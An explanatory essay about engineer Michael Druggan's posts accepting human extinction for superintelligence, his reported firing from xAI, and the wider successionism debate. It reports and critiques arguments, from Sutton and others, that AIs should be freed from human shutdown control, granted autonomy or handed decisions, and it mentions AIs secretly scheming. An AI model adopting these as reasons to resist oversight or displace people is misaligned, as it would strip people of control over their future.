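# Michael Druggan's posts, his dismissal from xAI, and the debate over AI succeeding humanity

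## What Druggan wrote, how he lost his job, and how people reacted

Michael Druggan is an engineer who, by the usual account, worked at xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded and that makes the chatbot Grok. People outside his field know him for a few short posts on X, the social network Musk also owns. He wrote that humanity could give up its place to a more intelligent machine successor, and that he could accept the danger to human beings. By the same account, xAI then dismissed him. The episode is small and poorly sourced, but it still comes up because Druggan bluntly stated, under his own name, a view that more eminent people had defended before him.

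That view is successionism, the position that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans died out. The Google cofounder Larry Page, the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella have all been associated with some version of it. The successor they have in mind is usually a superintelligence, or ASI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every mental task. In one of the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, Nate Soares, coauthor of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence slightly more strictly, as AI smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task.

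Successionists think superior minds should arise, but they disagree about what should happen to humans. Some think ordinary humans should live on beside these minds (the coexistence view), while others think the minds should replace humanity entirely (the replacement view). Druggan seems to hope for coexistence but tolerate replacement, which makes his position easy to misdescribe.

### The exchange on X

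The fullest version of the exchange is a second-hand transcript of several of Druggan's posts. It appears in an argument about him from around March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The transcript has no dates and identifies the other participants only by number.

It also begins mid-conversation, with Druggan replying "it won't and that's ok" to a post that is missing. That post was presumably about whether a superintelligence would spare human beings, since that is what everyone goes on to argue about. Druggan continued that humanity can "pass the torch to the new most intelligent species in the known universe". A second person replied, "I would prefer my child to live." Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest).

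The remark is cruel, and it uses the word "selfish" strangely. A selfish preference normally takes something from someone else, but a parent who wants a child to survive takes nothing from other parents, whose children would be in the same danger. The charge only makes sense if the loser is the future superintelligence, which the parent would give up to save the child. Druggan was counting the interests of a mind that nobody had yet built.

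A third person then suggested to Druggan that he saw human replacement and extinction as an upside. He denied it, writing, "In my ideal future humans coexist peacefully with ASI." He added that he did not regard extinction as a benefit in itself, but that superintelligence is "of such great value its a risk worth taking".

In his clarification, Druggan says he would choose a world with superintelligence and living humans over the same world without humans. Someone who wanted human extinction would choose the world without humans. By that comparison, Druggan does not want humans to go extinct, and it is inaccurate to write that he does.

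The choice can also be whether to build the superintelligence at all. Druggan never wrote anything this formal, but suppose building it has a probability p of killing everyone, and write V for the value of the superintelligence and H for the value of humanity's survival. Not building it yields H. Building it yields V for certain, plus H with probability 1 − p. Building therefore has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than p × H. If p is one in ten, that is true whenever the superintelligence is worth more than a tenth as much as humanity's survival.

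The phrase "a risk worth taking" suggests that p is well below 1. But "It won't and that's ok", if it refers to sparing humans, suggests that Druggan would go ahead with p at or near 1, and at p = 1 the condition becomes V greater than H. Someone who means both lines literally ranks a world of machines without humans above a world of humans without the machines. Druggan may rank them that way, or the first post may have been a flippant one-liner and the later one what he thinks. The transcript does not show which, and it contains no figure for the risk he would tolerate.

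Either way, the word "acceptable" makes him fit the definition of successionism. Paraphrases of his position vary in accuracy. One anonymous forum poster, describing what looks like the same case, wrote that whoever wrote the post would be fine with AI wiping out humanity, which is close. Another wrote that people had read the post as support for extinction, which goes further. One of the LessWrong readers recalled Druggan's position as "if ASI kills everyone, that is good, because ASI is the successor species" but warned that the memory might be faulty. The transcript suggests that it was faulty on this point.

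### The dismissal

When and why Druggan left xAI is much harder to establish than what he wrote. The reports that come closest are two anonymous threads on a forum run by Latenode, a workflow automation company. In *Worker at xAI fired for tweet about human extinction*, the poster had seen news that xAI had fired an employee over such a post and wanted to know more, including whether the employee was senior. The opening message contains no name, date or link. *Company worker terminated after controversial social media post about AI replacing humans* is about someone at an unnamed AI company.

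Neither thread names Druggan, but both match his posts closely enough that they probably concern him. The date of his dismissal depends on the same inference. A search index held a copy of the second thread on 7 December 2025, so if that thread is about Druggan, he had lost his job by then. No firmer date is available.

There is even less information about why he was dismissed. Searches under Druggan's name turned up no explanation from Musk, xAI or Druggan. People on the Latenode forum offered guesses, but their replies are very weak evidence about xAI. One supposed that his contract had a clause about public statements that hurt the company, and that either the publicity staff had flagged the post or investors had begun asking questions. Another bet that there had been earlier warnings, and a third thought the decision came from the lawyers. None of them claimed to have inside knowledge,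 and one poster who gave xAI advice admitted to not having seen the tweet. Several replies go on to recommend automated monitoring of employees' posts, and a couple of them suggest using Latenode's own product.

Musk's opinions suggest a possible motive, though they don't establish it. He has often presented himself as being on humanity's side. In court in 2026, he testified that Page had called him "a speciesist for being pro-human", according to a summary of CNBC's report in Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more weight merely because of its species. Given that history, Musk might well object to an engineer who sounds like Page.

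But Musk's other remarks are mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he questioned what purpose people would serve once machines did all the work. That same month Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, quoted him in *AI #125* as expecting AI to turn out well for humanity. Musk added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, and would at least like to be alive to see it. In 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk did not seem very concerned about human survival so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. That is a critic's reading, and Musk might dispute it. Because Musk has made statements on both sides, we can't infer from his views why xAI dismissed Druggan.

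Which posts came before the firing is also uncertain. "Selfish tbh" may have prompted it, but no source found for the episode ties the dismissal to a particular line. A LessWrong reader looking for evidence of Druggan's views added a link to one of his posts, and the post's identifying number, in which X encodes the time of posting, gives a date of 24 March 2026. If the firing happened before December 2025, Druggan was still posting on the subject months later, and at least one of the posts that people cite against him cannot have caused the firing.

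### Alarm, vetting and candor

The Latenode threads show how some strangers reacted to the story, though they are not a survey. The most common response was alarm. The person who started the second thread had read that about 10 percent of AI researchers think the same way as Druggan, but gave no source for the figure. Another commenter worried more about people who agree with him but keep quiet, since Druggan's views came to light only because he posted them publicly.

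One reply called for psychological evaluations of AI developers, saying that such evaluations keep people with harmful attitudes out of sensitive jobs in nuclear power and aviation. Another contributor compared Druggan to a structural engineer who thinks bridges should collapse. That is unfair to his position as he later explained it, because he did not call the collapse desirable. A closer comparison would be an engineer who thinks a bridge is so valuable that it should open despite a serious chance of collapse, though most people would not hire that engineer either.

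A more practical suggestion came from someone who described dealing with rogue developers in ordinary software work. They argued for controls that would prevent any single person or small group from making a catastrophic decision, whatever their beliefs. Unlike screening, such controls work just as well against people who never post anything.

Some people defended Druggan's freedom to speak but said little in favor of his opinion. One called it "total overkill" to fire somebody over a single tweet that neither threatened anyone nor broke a law. Another contributor, who claimed to know the venture capitalists who fund AI companies, disliked the view but made a better case for letting people express it. This contributor argued that firing people for such statements teaches others who share the belief to hide it, and that a hidden believer with access to powerful systems is more dangerous than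 one who posts. The alarmed poster's worry about people who keep quiet unintentionally supported the same argument. The argument rests on a guess about behavior, and no one in the thread had evidence for it.

Eight searches under Druggan's name found no established outlet that had reported on him. Two essays discuss the outlook he expressed without mentioning him. One is a Wall Street Journal piece of October 2025, and the other is *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), a hostile account by the philosopher Émile Torres that discusses Page, Faggella and others by name. Mowshowitz devoted much of *AI #125* to xAI's troubles in July 2025, but his sections on the company do not mention Druggan.

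Other departures from xAI got more attention than Druggan's. In February 2025 Windows Central covered Benjamin De Kraker, who had posted a ranking of AI systems for coding that mentioned the unreleased Grok 3. De Kraker wrote that xAI had told him to delete the post or be fired, and that he had resigned. In June 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported on Devin Kim, who was suing the company. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leadership. Reporters could draw on a long public statement from De Kraker and a court filing from Kim. No equivalent from Druggan turned up, which may be most of the reason his dismissal got less attention.

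### The argument on LessWrong

The most careful discussion of Druggan took place in the comments under another of Mowshowitz's newsletters, "AI #161 Part 2", which appeared around March 2026. Mowshowitz had closed it with a quotation from Druggan. One reader objected that Mowshowitz was treating the quotation as obviously terrible when it looked obviously sensible, and asked whether some context was missing.

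The reader who objected took Druggan, in the quotation, to be assuming that superintelligences already exist and asking what such a world would or should be like, which is different from wanting them to exist. If they did exist, and humans were, for the sake of argument, still around, the reader found it hard to take seriously the idea that humans should go on making the consequential decisions about economic policy and legal frameworks.

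The argument covered two cases. If there are many superintelligences, the economy and everything else will presumably change at their speed, and putting "excruciatingly slow humans" in charge would be unworkable. If there is only one, a so-called singleton with no rivals, the prospects are better. It could enforce a few hard limits, above all a ban on creating other superintelligences, and leave people a great deal of freedom within them. Some futures of that kind could be good, but it would be odd to say that humans remain in control in them, since the machine sets the limits.

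One commenter in the thread accepted much of this but disputed the inference, drawing a sharp distinction between delegating decisions and losing control permanently, even if the loss of control kills nobody. Unlike permanent disempowerment, the commenter argued, delegation leaves humanity the chance to grow at its own pace, perhaps into something superintelligent itself, and eventually to take back control over meaningful resources. A handoff, meaning a deliberate transfer of major decisions from humans to AI, could be either.

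The distinction does answer the argument from speed. Humans being too slow to run an economy of superintelligences is a good reason to let something faster run it, just as a patient's ignorance is a good reason to let a surgeon operate. But it is no reason for humans to give up the right to take back control, just as the patient needn't give up the right to change surgeons. The reply leaves open how people would hold on to that right against something so much more capable than they are. If they keep it only because the superintelligence chooses to honor it, the difference between lending control and losing it depends on the superintelligence's goodwill, and the first reader's singleton becomes a possibility again.

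Other readers supplied context. One wrote that Druggan "loudly does not care about x-risk", the forum's shorthand for risks to humanity's survival. The quotation included a remark that a superintelligence which is not benevolent "probably just kills us". The same reader agreed that the words were sensible enough on their own, but suggested that while most people would mean the remark as a warning, Druggan was implying that this would be a good thing. Asked whether Druggan actually wants superintelligence to exist, the reader answered that this is his stated position, as far as they could recall.

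The transcript supports the reader on that last point, since people call something a risk worth taking only if they want it. The silent addition is less fair. Going by his clarification, Druggan would add that he is willing to accept people being killed as a consequence, which is bad enough. His image of passing the torch also does little to support those who found him sensible on the question of lending control or losing it, because a runner who passes the torch does not expect to get it back.

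## The case for letting AI succeed humanity

Long before Druggan's posts, people argued that machines could inherit the world with humanity's blessing. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, produced by human minds instead of human genes. Parents expect their children to outlive them and often hope their children will surpass them. If machines are children in the sense that matters, the family would continue even in a future without humans.

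Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile survey of views like Moravec's, quotes a 1989 article in which, by his own description, he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has entered its final century and suggests ways to speed things up. He thought machines would soon manage their own design and construction, and would then no longer need human society. In his account, a four-billion-year arms race among genes produced brains clever enough to build something that does without genes. Most of this is prediction, and his cheerfulness depends on seeing the machines as humanity's children.

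### Page's argument with Musk

Larry Page's version is the most famous, but it comes second-hand from the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled an argument between Page and Musk in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The argument took place at Musk's 2015 birthday party, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, an article about the Wall Street Journal's October 2025 essay on successionists. Page did not answer the Journal's request for comment.

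According to Tegmark, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page said the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and would have to be digital to do so. When Musk objected, Page accused him of speciesism against silicon-based beings. Musk's later testimony supports Tegmark's account of that accusation, though Musk was a party to the argument.

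The charge of speciesism rests on a serious argument that if people matter because they can think and feel, then a mind that thinks and feels should matter too, whatever it is made of. But that argument supports only equal consideration for machines, and someone could accept it completely and still want humans and machines to live side by side. To favor humans stepping aside, Page would also need to claim that free digital minds would almost certainly produce a good outcome, which is a forecast about their behavior. Truthdig describes Page as wanting humans to build their successors and then get out of the way, but the remarks it quotes from him don't go that far.

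Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who leads a movement called effective accelerationism, makes a similar point about space. Truthdig quotes him as saying that humans are poorly adapted to other planets, so "some other form of life" will go to the stars one way or another. He also warns that those who care only about their own team are not guaranteed to always win. The movement wants AI developed as fast as possible, but its supporters disagree about what that means for people. The investor Garry Tan says it does not mean replacing humans with robots, while an issue of the movement's newsletter says that the ideology is not "human-centric" and that any flourishing consciousness is good.

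### Sutton on what will happen and what should

Richard Sutton has explained his views in public at far greater length than Page. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial, error and reward, and he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has since cofounded Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

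In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
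4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

The first step matters because a united humanity could, in principle, decide not to build superintelligence. The argument depends most on the last step, but Sutton offers little support for it beyond saying that all four steps seem sure to happen. His conclusion is also broader than the word "succession" suggests. It covers "augmented humans" as well as AI, so some of the successors might be people, or at least have started out as people.

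Even if all four steps are true, succession might not be good. Someone could accept them and still dread the result, just as people accept that they will die. Sutton acknowledged this to Patel, saying that the possibilities include good outcomes, less good ones and bad ones. Elsewhere, though, he treats inevitability as a reason to welcome succession. In *The future of AI*, a lecture abstract, he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. Truthdig quotes him going further, saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist". If succession is inevitable, resisting it may be futile, but Sutton would need another argument to show that people should be proud of it.

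Sutton thinks that smarter beings will be made and may become powerful, and he sees no reason why that would be bad. As part of his case, he told Patel that the universe has had four great stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and now life is giving rise to designed entities. People already make new intelligent beings by having children, but they do it without understanding how intelligence works. Designers who understood it could change it deliberately, and AIs could go on to design other AIs. Sutton calls this a major transition for the universe and says humans should be proud of starting it.

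Sutton also thinks humanity has less to lose than people assume. He told Patel that the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and that humanity's track record is not very good, which makes him open to change. He warned against feeling entitled because humans were here first. Landymore repeats Sutton's remarks to the Journal that there is nothing sacred about human DNA or biology, and that most species go extinct. Sutton thinks humans are the most interesting part of the universe for now, but may not always be. He thought humanity's passing "would be OK" if humanity were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, but he did not say that it is doing so.

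Like Moravec, Sutton compares AIs to children. He asked the Journal whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, since much of the debate about AI assumes that humans should have such a button for AIs. He was more tentative with Patel, saying that people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. He found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

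The comparison shapes his politics. He writes in his lecture abstract that we should treat AIs as we should treat people, avoiding centralized control based on fear and seeking decentralized cooperation. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he argued at a 2023 panel that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the whole future should go, and that people do better to work on their own goals and families.

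But Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point. His critics often leave that condition out. The condition is hard to reconcile with telling people not to resist, because if succession has to be voluntary, those who don't want it must be free to refuse.

### Which machines would deserve to take over

Sutton says little about which machines would make good successors. Others think the answer depends on whether a machine is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that machine. On this view, two superintelligences could behave identically and only one of them would deserve to succeed humanity. In *On the Future* (2018), the astronomer Martin Rees thought a future that belonged to intelligent machines would be bleak if they were zombies, with no inner experience. But he asked why humans should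 not welcome their dominance if they were conscious.

Daniel Faggella defines a worthy successor as an AI so valuable that humans should be content to be replaced by it. He wants it to be conscious and to have what he calls autopoiesis, a capacity to keep developing and to generate new powers and new kinds of experience. He considers humans one stage in a long development of minds and sees no reason to think that value stops growing at the human stage. He told the Journal, in a line Landymore repeats, that the permanent home of all moral value will not be "opposable thumbs".

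By Faggella's standard, if an AI without consciousness displaced humanity, nothing worthwhile would have replaced humans. He therefore wants developers to wait until they have good reason to believe that what they are building is worthy. Accelerationists are also willing to see humans surpassed, but they want it to happen sooner.

Faggella has organized events on the subject, including a symposium in New York in September 2025. Dissenters have attended too. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, at an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor. Carson told the audience that he wanted AI to allow human flourishing and that it could be "just a tool for us", nearly the opposite of the event's theme.

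### Replacement, or a handoff with a reserve for humans

The philosopher Derek Shiller defends one of the most extreme versions of the replacement view. Truthdig quotes his argument that engineers may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. If so, he argues, humans "should engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. Druggan accepted extinction as a risk, whereas Shiller proposes it deliberately because he assumes that humans and their successors would compete for the same resources.

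*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should come to make most high-stakes decisions, but it doesn't call for humans to disappear. It argues that AIs could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change. Developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped humans without regard to morality. The author compares the change to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to somebody else. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a writer who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research institute, but the essay is a personal guest post, not a statement of the institute's position.

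The AIs would have to be reflective, meaning that they take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their values in response. The essay illustrates why this matters with a dispute in population ethics. Under totalism, a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare. On critical-level theories, an extra happy life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the largest sum came from creating enormous numbers of barely happy beings, totalists would call that world ideal, while critical-level theorists might think it worse than nothing. By totalist standards, the critical-level theorists' ideal world might contain only about 1 percent of the value possible. A civilization spread across the galaxies could therefore lose nearly all the value it might have had if it chose the wrong theory.

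Bentham's Bulldog then guesses at the size of the loss. A future optimized for a compromise among reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth of one optimized for the correct values. The author expects that if humans stay in charge, nobody will steer the future toward any particular values, and guesses that such a future would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise. Together, these guesses imply that human control would forfeit more than 99 percent of the future's potential value. The conclusion depends heavily on the guesses, and the author leaves much of their defense to later essays.

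Before the handoff, there would have to be strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly scheming. They would also need real ability in philosophy, preferences that were stable but open to revision, intelligence far beyond ours, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. None of these conditions gives humans a right to take control back afterward.

The essay suggests a deal over territory in which present values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. People would keep a say over the things they care about most, and the AIs would give up very little, since nearly all of the universe is far away. This is a version of the coexistence view, and it avoids Shiller's conflict over resources by assuming there is enough space for everyone.

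### Druggan's gamble with numbers

If Rees is right that the machine has to be conscious, Druggan's claim that superintelligence is worth the risk involves a second gamble, on whether the machine would have any moral worth. The simpler comparison of V with p × H left out the possibility that it would have none. The version below includes that possibility. It is again a reconstruction, and it uses made-up numbers.

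As before, H is the value of humanity's survival and p is the chance that building the machine ends humanity. S replaces V and is the value of a superintelligence that has moral worth, and q is the chance that it has such worth. Building is then worth qS + (1 − p)H and never building is worth H, so building is better when qS is greater than pH.

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, S has to be more than five times H. If the machine were certain to have moral worth, S would only have to be more than half of H, so the doubt about its worth makes the required value of S ten times as high. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be thousands of times as valuable as humanity's future would still build it.

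The calculation assumes that:

- the value of humans and the value of machines can be measured on one scale and added together;
- a superintelligence with no moral worth counts as zero, although one that suffered or caused suffering could be worse than nothing;
- humans who survive keep the whole value of their future, with nothing lost through disempowerment and nothing gained from the machine's help;
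- it is right to maximize expected value even when everyone's life is at stake and most people have not agreed to the bet.

The inequality holds whether or not the two chances are independent, as long as the values simply add. Independence does affect the probability that humanity dies and leaves nothing of value behind. If the chances are independent, that probability is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. Faggella wants to wait in order to avoid this outcome.

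Comparing building now with never building also leaves out the option of building later. Suppose S is ten times H. Building now then has an expected value of 1.5H, which is better than never building. But if a delay raised q from 0.1 to 0.5 and left p unchanged, building later would be worth 5.5H, minus any value lost through the delay. The more valuable a worthy superintelligence would be, the more there is to gain from raising the odds of getting one. So Druggan's belief in its great value, which he gave as a reason to accept the risk, can also be a reason to wait, provided that waiting improves the odds and preserves the chance to build.

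### How many AI researchers agree

Nobody seems to have counted the people who think humans should make way for AI. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the Journal that they are few but hold positions of great influence. The journalist Jasmine Sun gave a similar impression when she spoke to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. Sun had been holding long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies, and had met prominent people in AI who were indifferent to human control or preferred that AIs take over. One of them worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence arrives. Another was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

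Sun did not think this belief was common inside the companies. The people she described want AIs to run governments and corporations, which, unlike Druggan's position, is compatible with everyone staying alive. Sun and Lanier both reported impressions from circles they know well, and neither gave a percentage.

A figure of 5 to 10 percent circulates online, usually without a source, and someone discussing what was probably Druggan's case had read that it was 10 percent. The closest thing to an origin is an estimate that one AI researcher published in 2024. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, the researcher thought that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, were okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. The researcher did not take a random sample or ask everyone the same question, so the 10 percent figure is the upper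 end of one person's guess.

Similar numbers appear in real surveys, as estimates of how likely extinction is. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers, the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similar from advanced AI, or 10 percent on one version of the question. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may be horrified by it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the published report of that survey, covers 2,778 researchers and their predictions about AI's progress and effects. It does not report how many of them would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

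## The case against, and where the two sides part

### Comparing humans with machines

Sigal Samuel, who reported on the worthy successor symposium for Vox, thinks successionists are mistaken to imagine looking at the universe from outside and asking whether humans or machines would add more value to it. She argues that no such viewpoint exists. Value is always value to someone, she writes, and "we're valuable to us".

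A successionist can accept that and point out that a conscious machine would be someone too. Its life would have value to it, and trillions of such machines might have far more at stake than eight billion people. Counting only what humans value looks like speciesism again. But refusing to build a superintelligence requires very little partiality, because it harms no one who exists. To call the refusal a moral failing, successionists have to hold the totalist view that each happy being left uncreated makes the world worse, which many people don't believe.

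Samuel does not want to keep humans as they are. She points out that farming reshaped human jaws by changing what people ate. She thinks defending a fixed set of human traits is not enough, and she reads a recent encyclical by Pope Leo as doing that. She wants a new humanism that can help people decide which changes to the species to embrace and which to refuse. This makes her position more flexible but also harder to defend, because if humans may change a great deal, it is hard to say when their descendants stop being "us".

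David Price, who wrote the Wall Street Journal's October 2025 essay on successionists, objected that anyone who ranks beings by intelligence must also rank humans. If a superintelligence deserves the future because it is smarter than people, then smart people deserve it more than others do. Successionists could reply that every being above some threshold counts equally, but then a superintelligence would count no more than a person, and the case for replacing people would have to rest on the number of beings. They could also rank beings by something other than intelligence, as Faggella does with consciousness and the capacity to develop. But people probably differ in that capacity too, so the same objection would apply.

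A 2026 essay on LessWrong questions whether any single measure would be enough. In its example, a walker meets a "forest successionist" who offers more of whatever the walker likes about the forest, using plastic plants and drones. The walker can't list everything that makes a forest good, so anything built from the list will leave something out. Mathematical measures do no better. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce a thing, is highest for random noise. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, is highest when everything is a thin cloud of gas.

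Commenters replied that this defeats only crude versions of successionism. One agreed that plastic plants would make a worse forest, and described a better one with trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The same commenter imagined a future person who knows a particular AI to be compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and would rather have it as a descendant than have children. That person prefers the AI because they think well of it, not because they are maximizing a formula.

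The example shows that someone can reject every crude measure and still want a successor. But the person in it is choosing their own heir, not everyone's. The commenter also values variety and would not want the better forest to replace all the others, which fits the coexistence view better than the replacement view.

Thought experiments like these can rule out a bad measure, but they can't show that a good one exists. If there is no good measure, the critics also lose an argument, because they could no longer say that a human future would be better than a machine one. They would have to argue from people's rights instead.

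### Why the view appeals to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) asks why the view spreads and sets aside whether it is true. Most people who work on advanced AI know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous but build it anyway. Kulveit argues that this causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Becoming obsolete is also a sad prospect, and extinction is dreadful to think about. An ideology that presents humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves all of this, so it will tend to spread. Kulveit expects the pressure to adopt it to be strongest among those closest to the work.

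An explanation like this can't show that a belief is false, since people can find comfort in the truth. But if AI researchers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was right, the fact that some eminent ones believe it is weak evidence for it, though their arguments are unaffected. The same reasoning applies to the critics, because natural selection would have given people a strong wish for their descendants to survive whether or not that was best for the universe.

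Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on Kulveit's post that it is bad form to analyze opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. Kulveit's account does predict that successionism is more common near the leading AI companies than far from them, but nobody seems to have tested this. Even if the prediction is correct, the reason could instead be that people who like the idea of superior machines are more likely to build them.

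Kulveit puts his direct arguments against successionism in an appendix. In the best of them, he accuses successionists of a motte-and-bailey. He says they claim that the kind of succession we are likely to get, if nobody prevents it, will be good, then retreat when challenged to the more modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be good. The LessWrong commenter's compassionate AI supports only the modest claim. Faggella can avoid the accusation because he wants developers to wait for a worthy machine, but accelerationists need the bolder claim.

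### Living beside posthumans

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the word "successionism". On Torres's account, successionists want independent superintelligences to displace humans the way an invasive species takes over an island. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but want people to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres argues that ordinary humans would die out either way, and that the word distracts from the people who hope to upload themselves.

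Torres's examples show that powerful people take posthumans seriously, but not that they want biological humans to die out. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out. In 2025 Torres cited an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should survive before answering yes.

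A remark Musk made in October 2026 is harder to explain away. He wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", as Torres recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Many readers concluded that Musk wanted machines to replace humans, though he didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterward.

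In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) doubts that merging with AIs would help humans keep up with them. He points out that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. People merged with AIs might outperform AIs alone for a similar period, but Alexander expects that period to be over before anyone can carry out the merger.

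Torres also argues that the coexistence view would in practice amount to the replacement view. Once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would have no economic, scientific or political use, but would still consume resources that posthumans thought they could use better. Torres sees no reason why posthumans would keep humans around. If Torres is right, Druggan's ideal of humans coexisting peacefully with superintelligence could not last, and would end in the outcome he had accepted only as a risk.

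The argument assumes that posthumans would care about efficiency and not about people. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilization that could capture the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth to humans, and even a slight regard for humans would be enough reason to do so. But posthumans with no such regard would take Earth's share too, and before they expanded into space, Earth's resources would be nearly all they had.

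Kindness alone might not save humans either. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wondering whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. A kind superintelligence that agreed might let humanity die out gently. Coexistence therefore needs a superintelligence that both cares about people and respects their wish to go on as they are. Torres gives good reasons not to expect one by default, but does not show that building one is impossible.

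*The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026) links to another of Druggan's posts, which called for building a worthy successor. By Torres's paraphrase, Druggan added that if the successor harvested the atoms in people's bodies to build data centers, humanity should "accept that fate". The post's identifying number dates it to February 2025. Torres also writes that Musk quickly fired Druggan after learning of the post. This account is more definite than the anonymous threads and names both men, but Torres gives no source for Musk's part in the dismissal.

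### Consciousness

An AI company researcher at the New York symposium gave Vox an argument for succession that doesn't depend on Faggella's requirement that a successor be conscious. He said AIs have learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. But preserving human writing isn't enough to make something humanity's heir, since a library does that too.

AIs' own statements are poor evidence of whether they are conscious. Kulveit points out that personas that claim to be conscious can win attention and resources from users, while companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious. Both pressures would affect what a model says whether or not it felt anything.

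Scientists have not yet confirmed, in humans and other animals, a theory of consciousness that clearly implies whether computers can be conscious. Such a theory would do much to settle the matter, but governments may have to decide without one. Torres fears that AI companies will persuade governments to grant AIs moral standing. Under utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, the interests of trillions of AIs could then outweigh those of all living people, and humans might lose out gradually without anyone attacking them. But if the AIs could suffer, ignoring them would also be a terrible mistake.

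Alexander writes that some concern would remain even if AIs were provably conscious, lived as individuals and cared about art and philosophy.

### Consent to the risk

Druggan's "risk worth taking" would fall mostly on people who never agreed to it. Kulveit writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to rely on force or trickery. He adds that people alive now have no right to make extinction-level decisions for everyone who might live later. Torres claims that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want superintelligence to take over. This claim is rhetoric rather than a survey result, but it is hard to imagine a worldwide vote going the other way.

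Successionists can answer that people impose risks on one another all the time. Drivers endanger strangers, and governments have built nuclear weapons without asking the rest of the world. Refusing to build superintelligence also affects people who have no say, including anyone its medical discoveries would have saved. The comparison with driving works for small risks that laws can limit and whose victims courts can compensate, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The comparison with nuclear weapons is closer, though many people think governments had no right to take that risk either.

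Assigning the superintelligence a higher value in the expected-value calculation doesn't answer the objection. A person still has the right to refuse a bet when someone else stands to win more from it, unless high enough stakes override rights.

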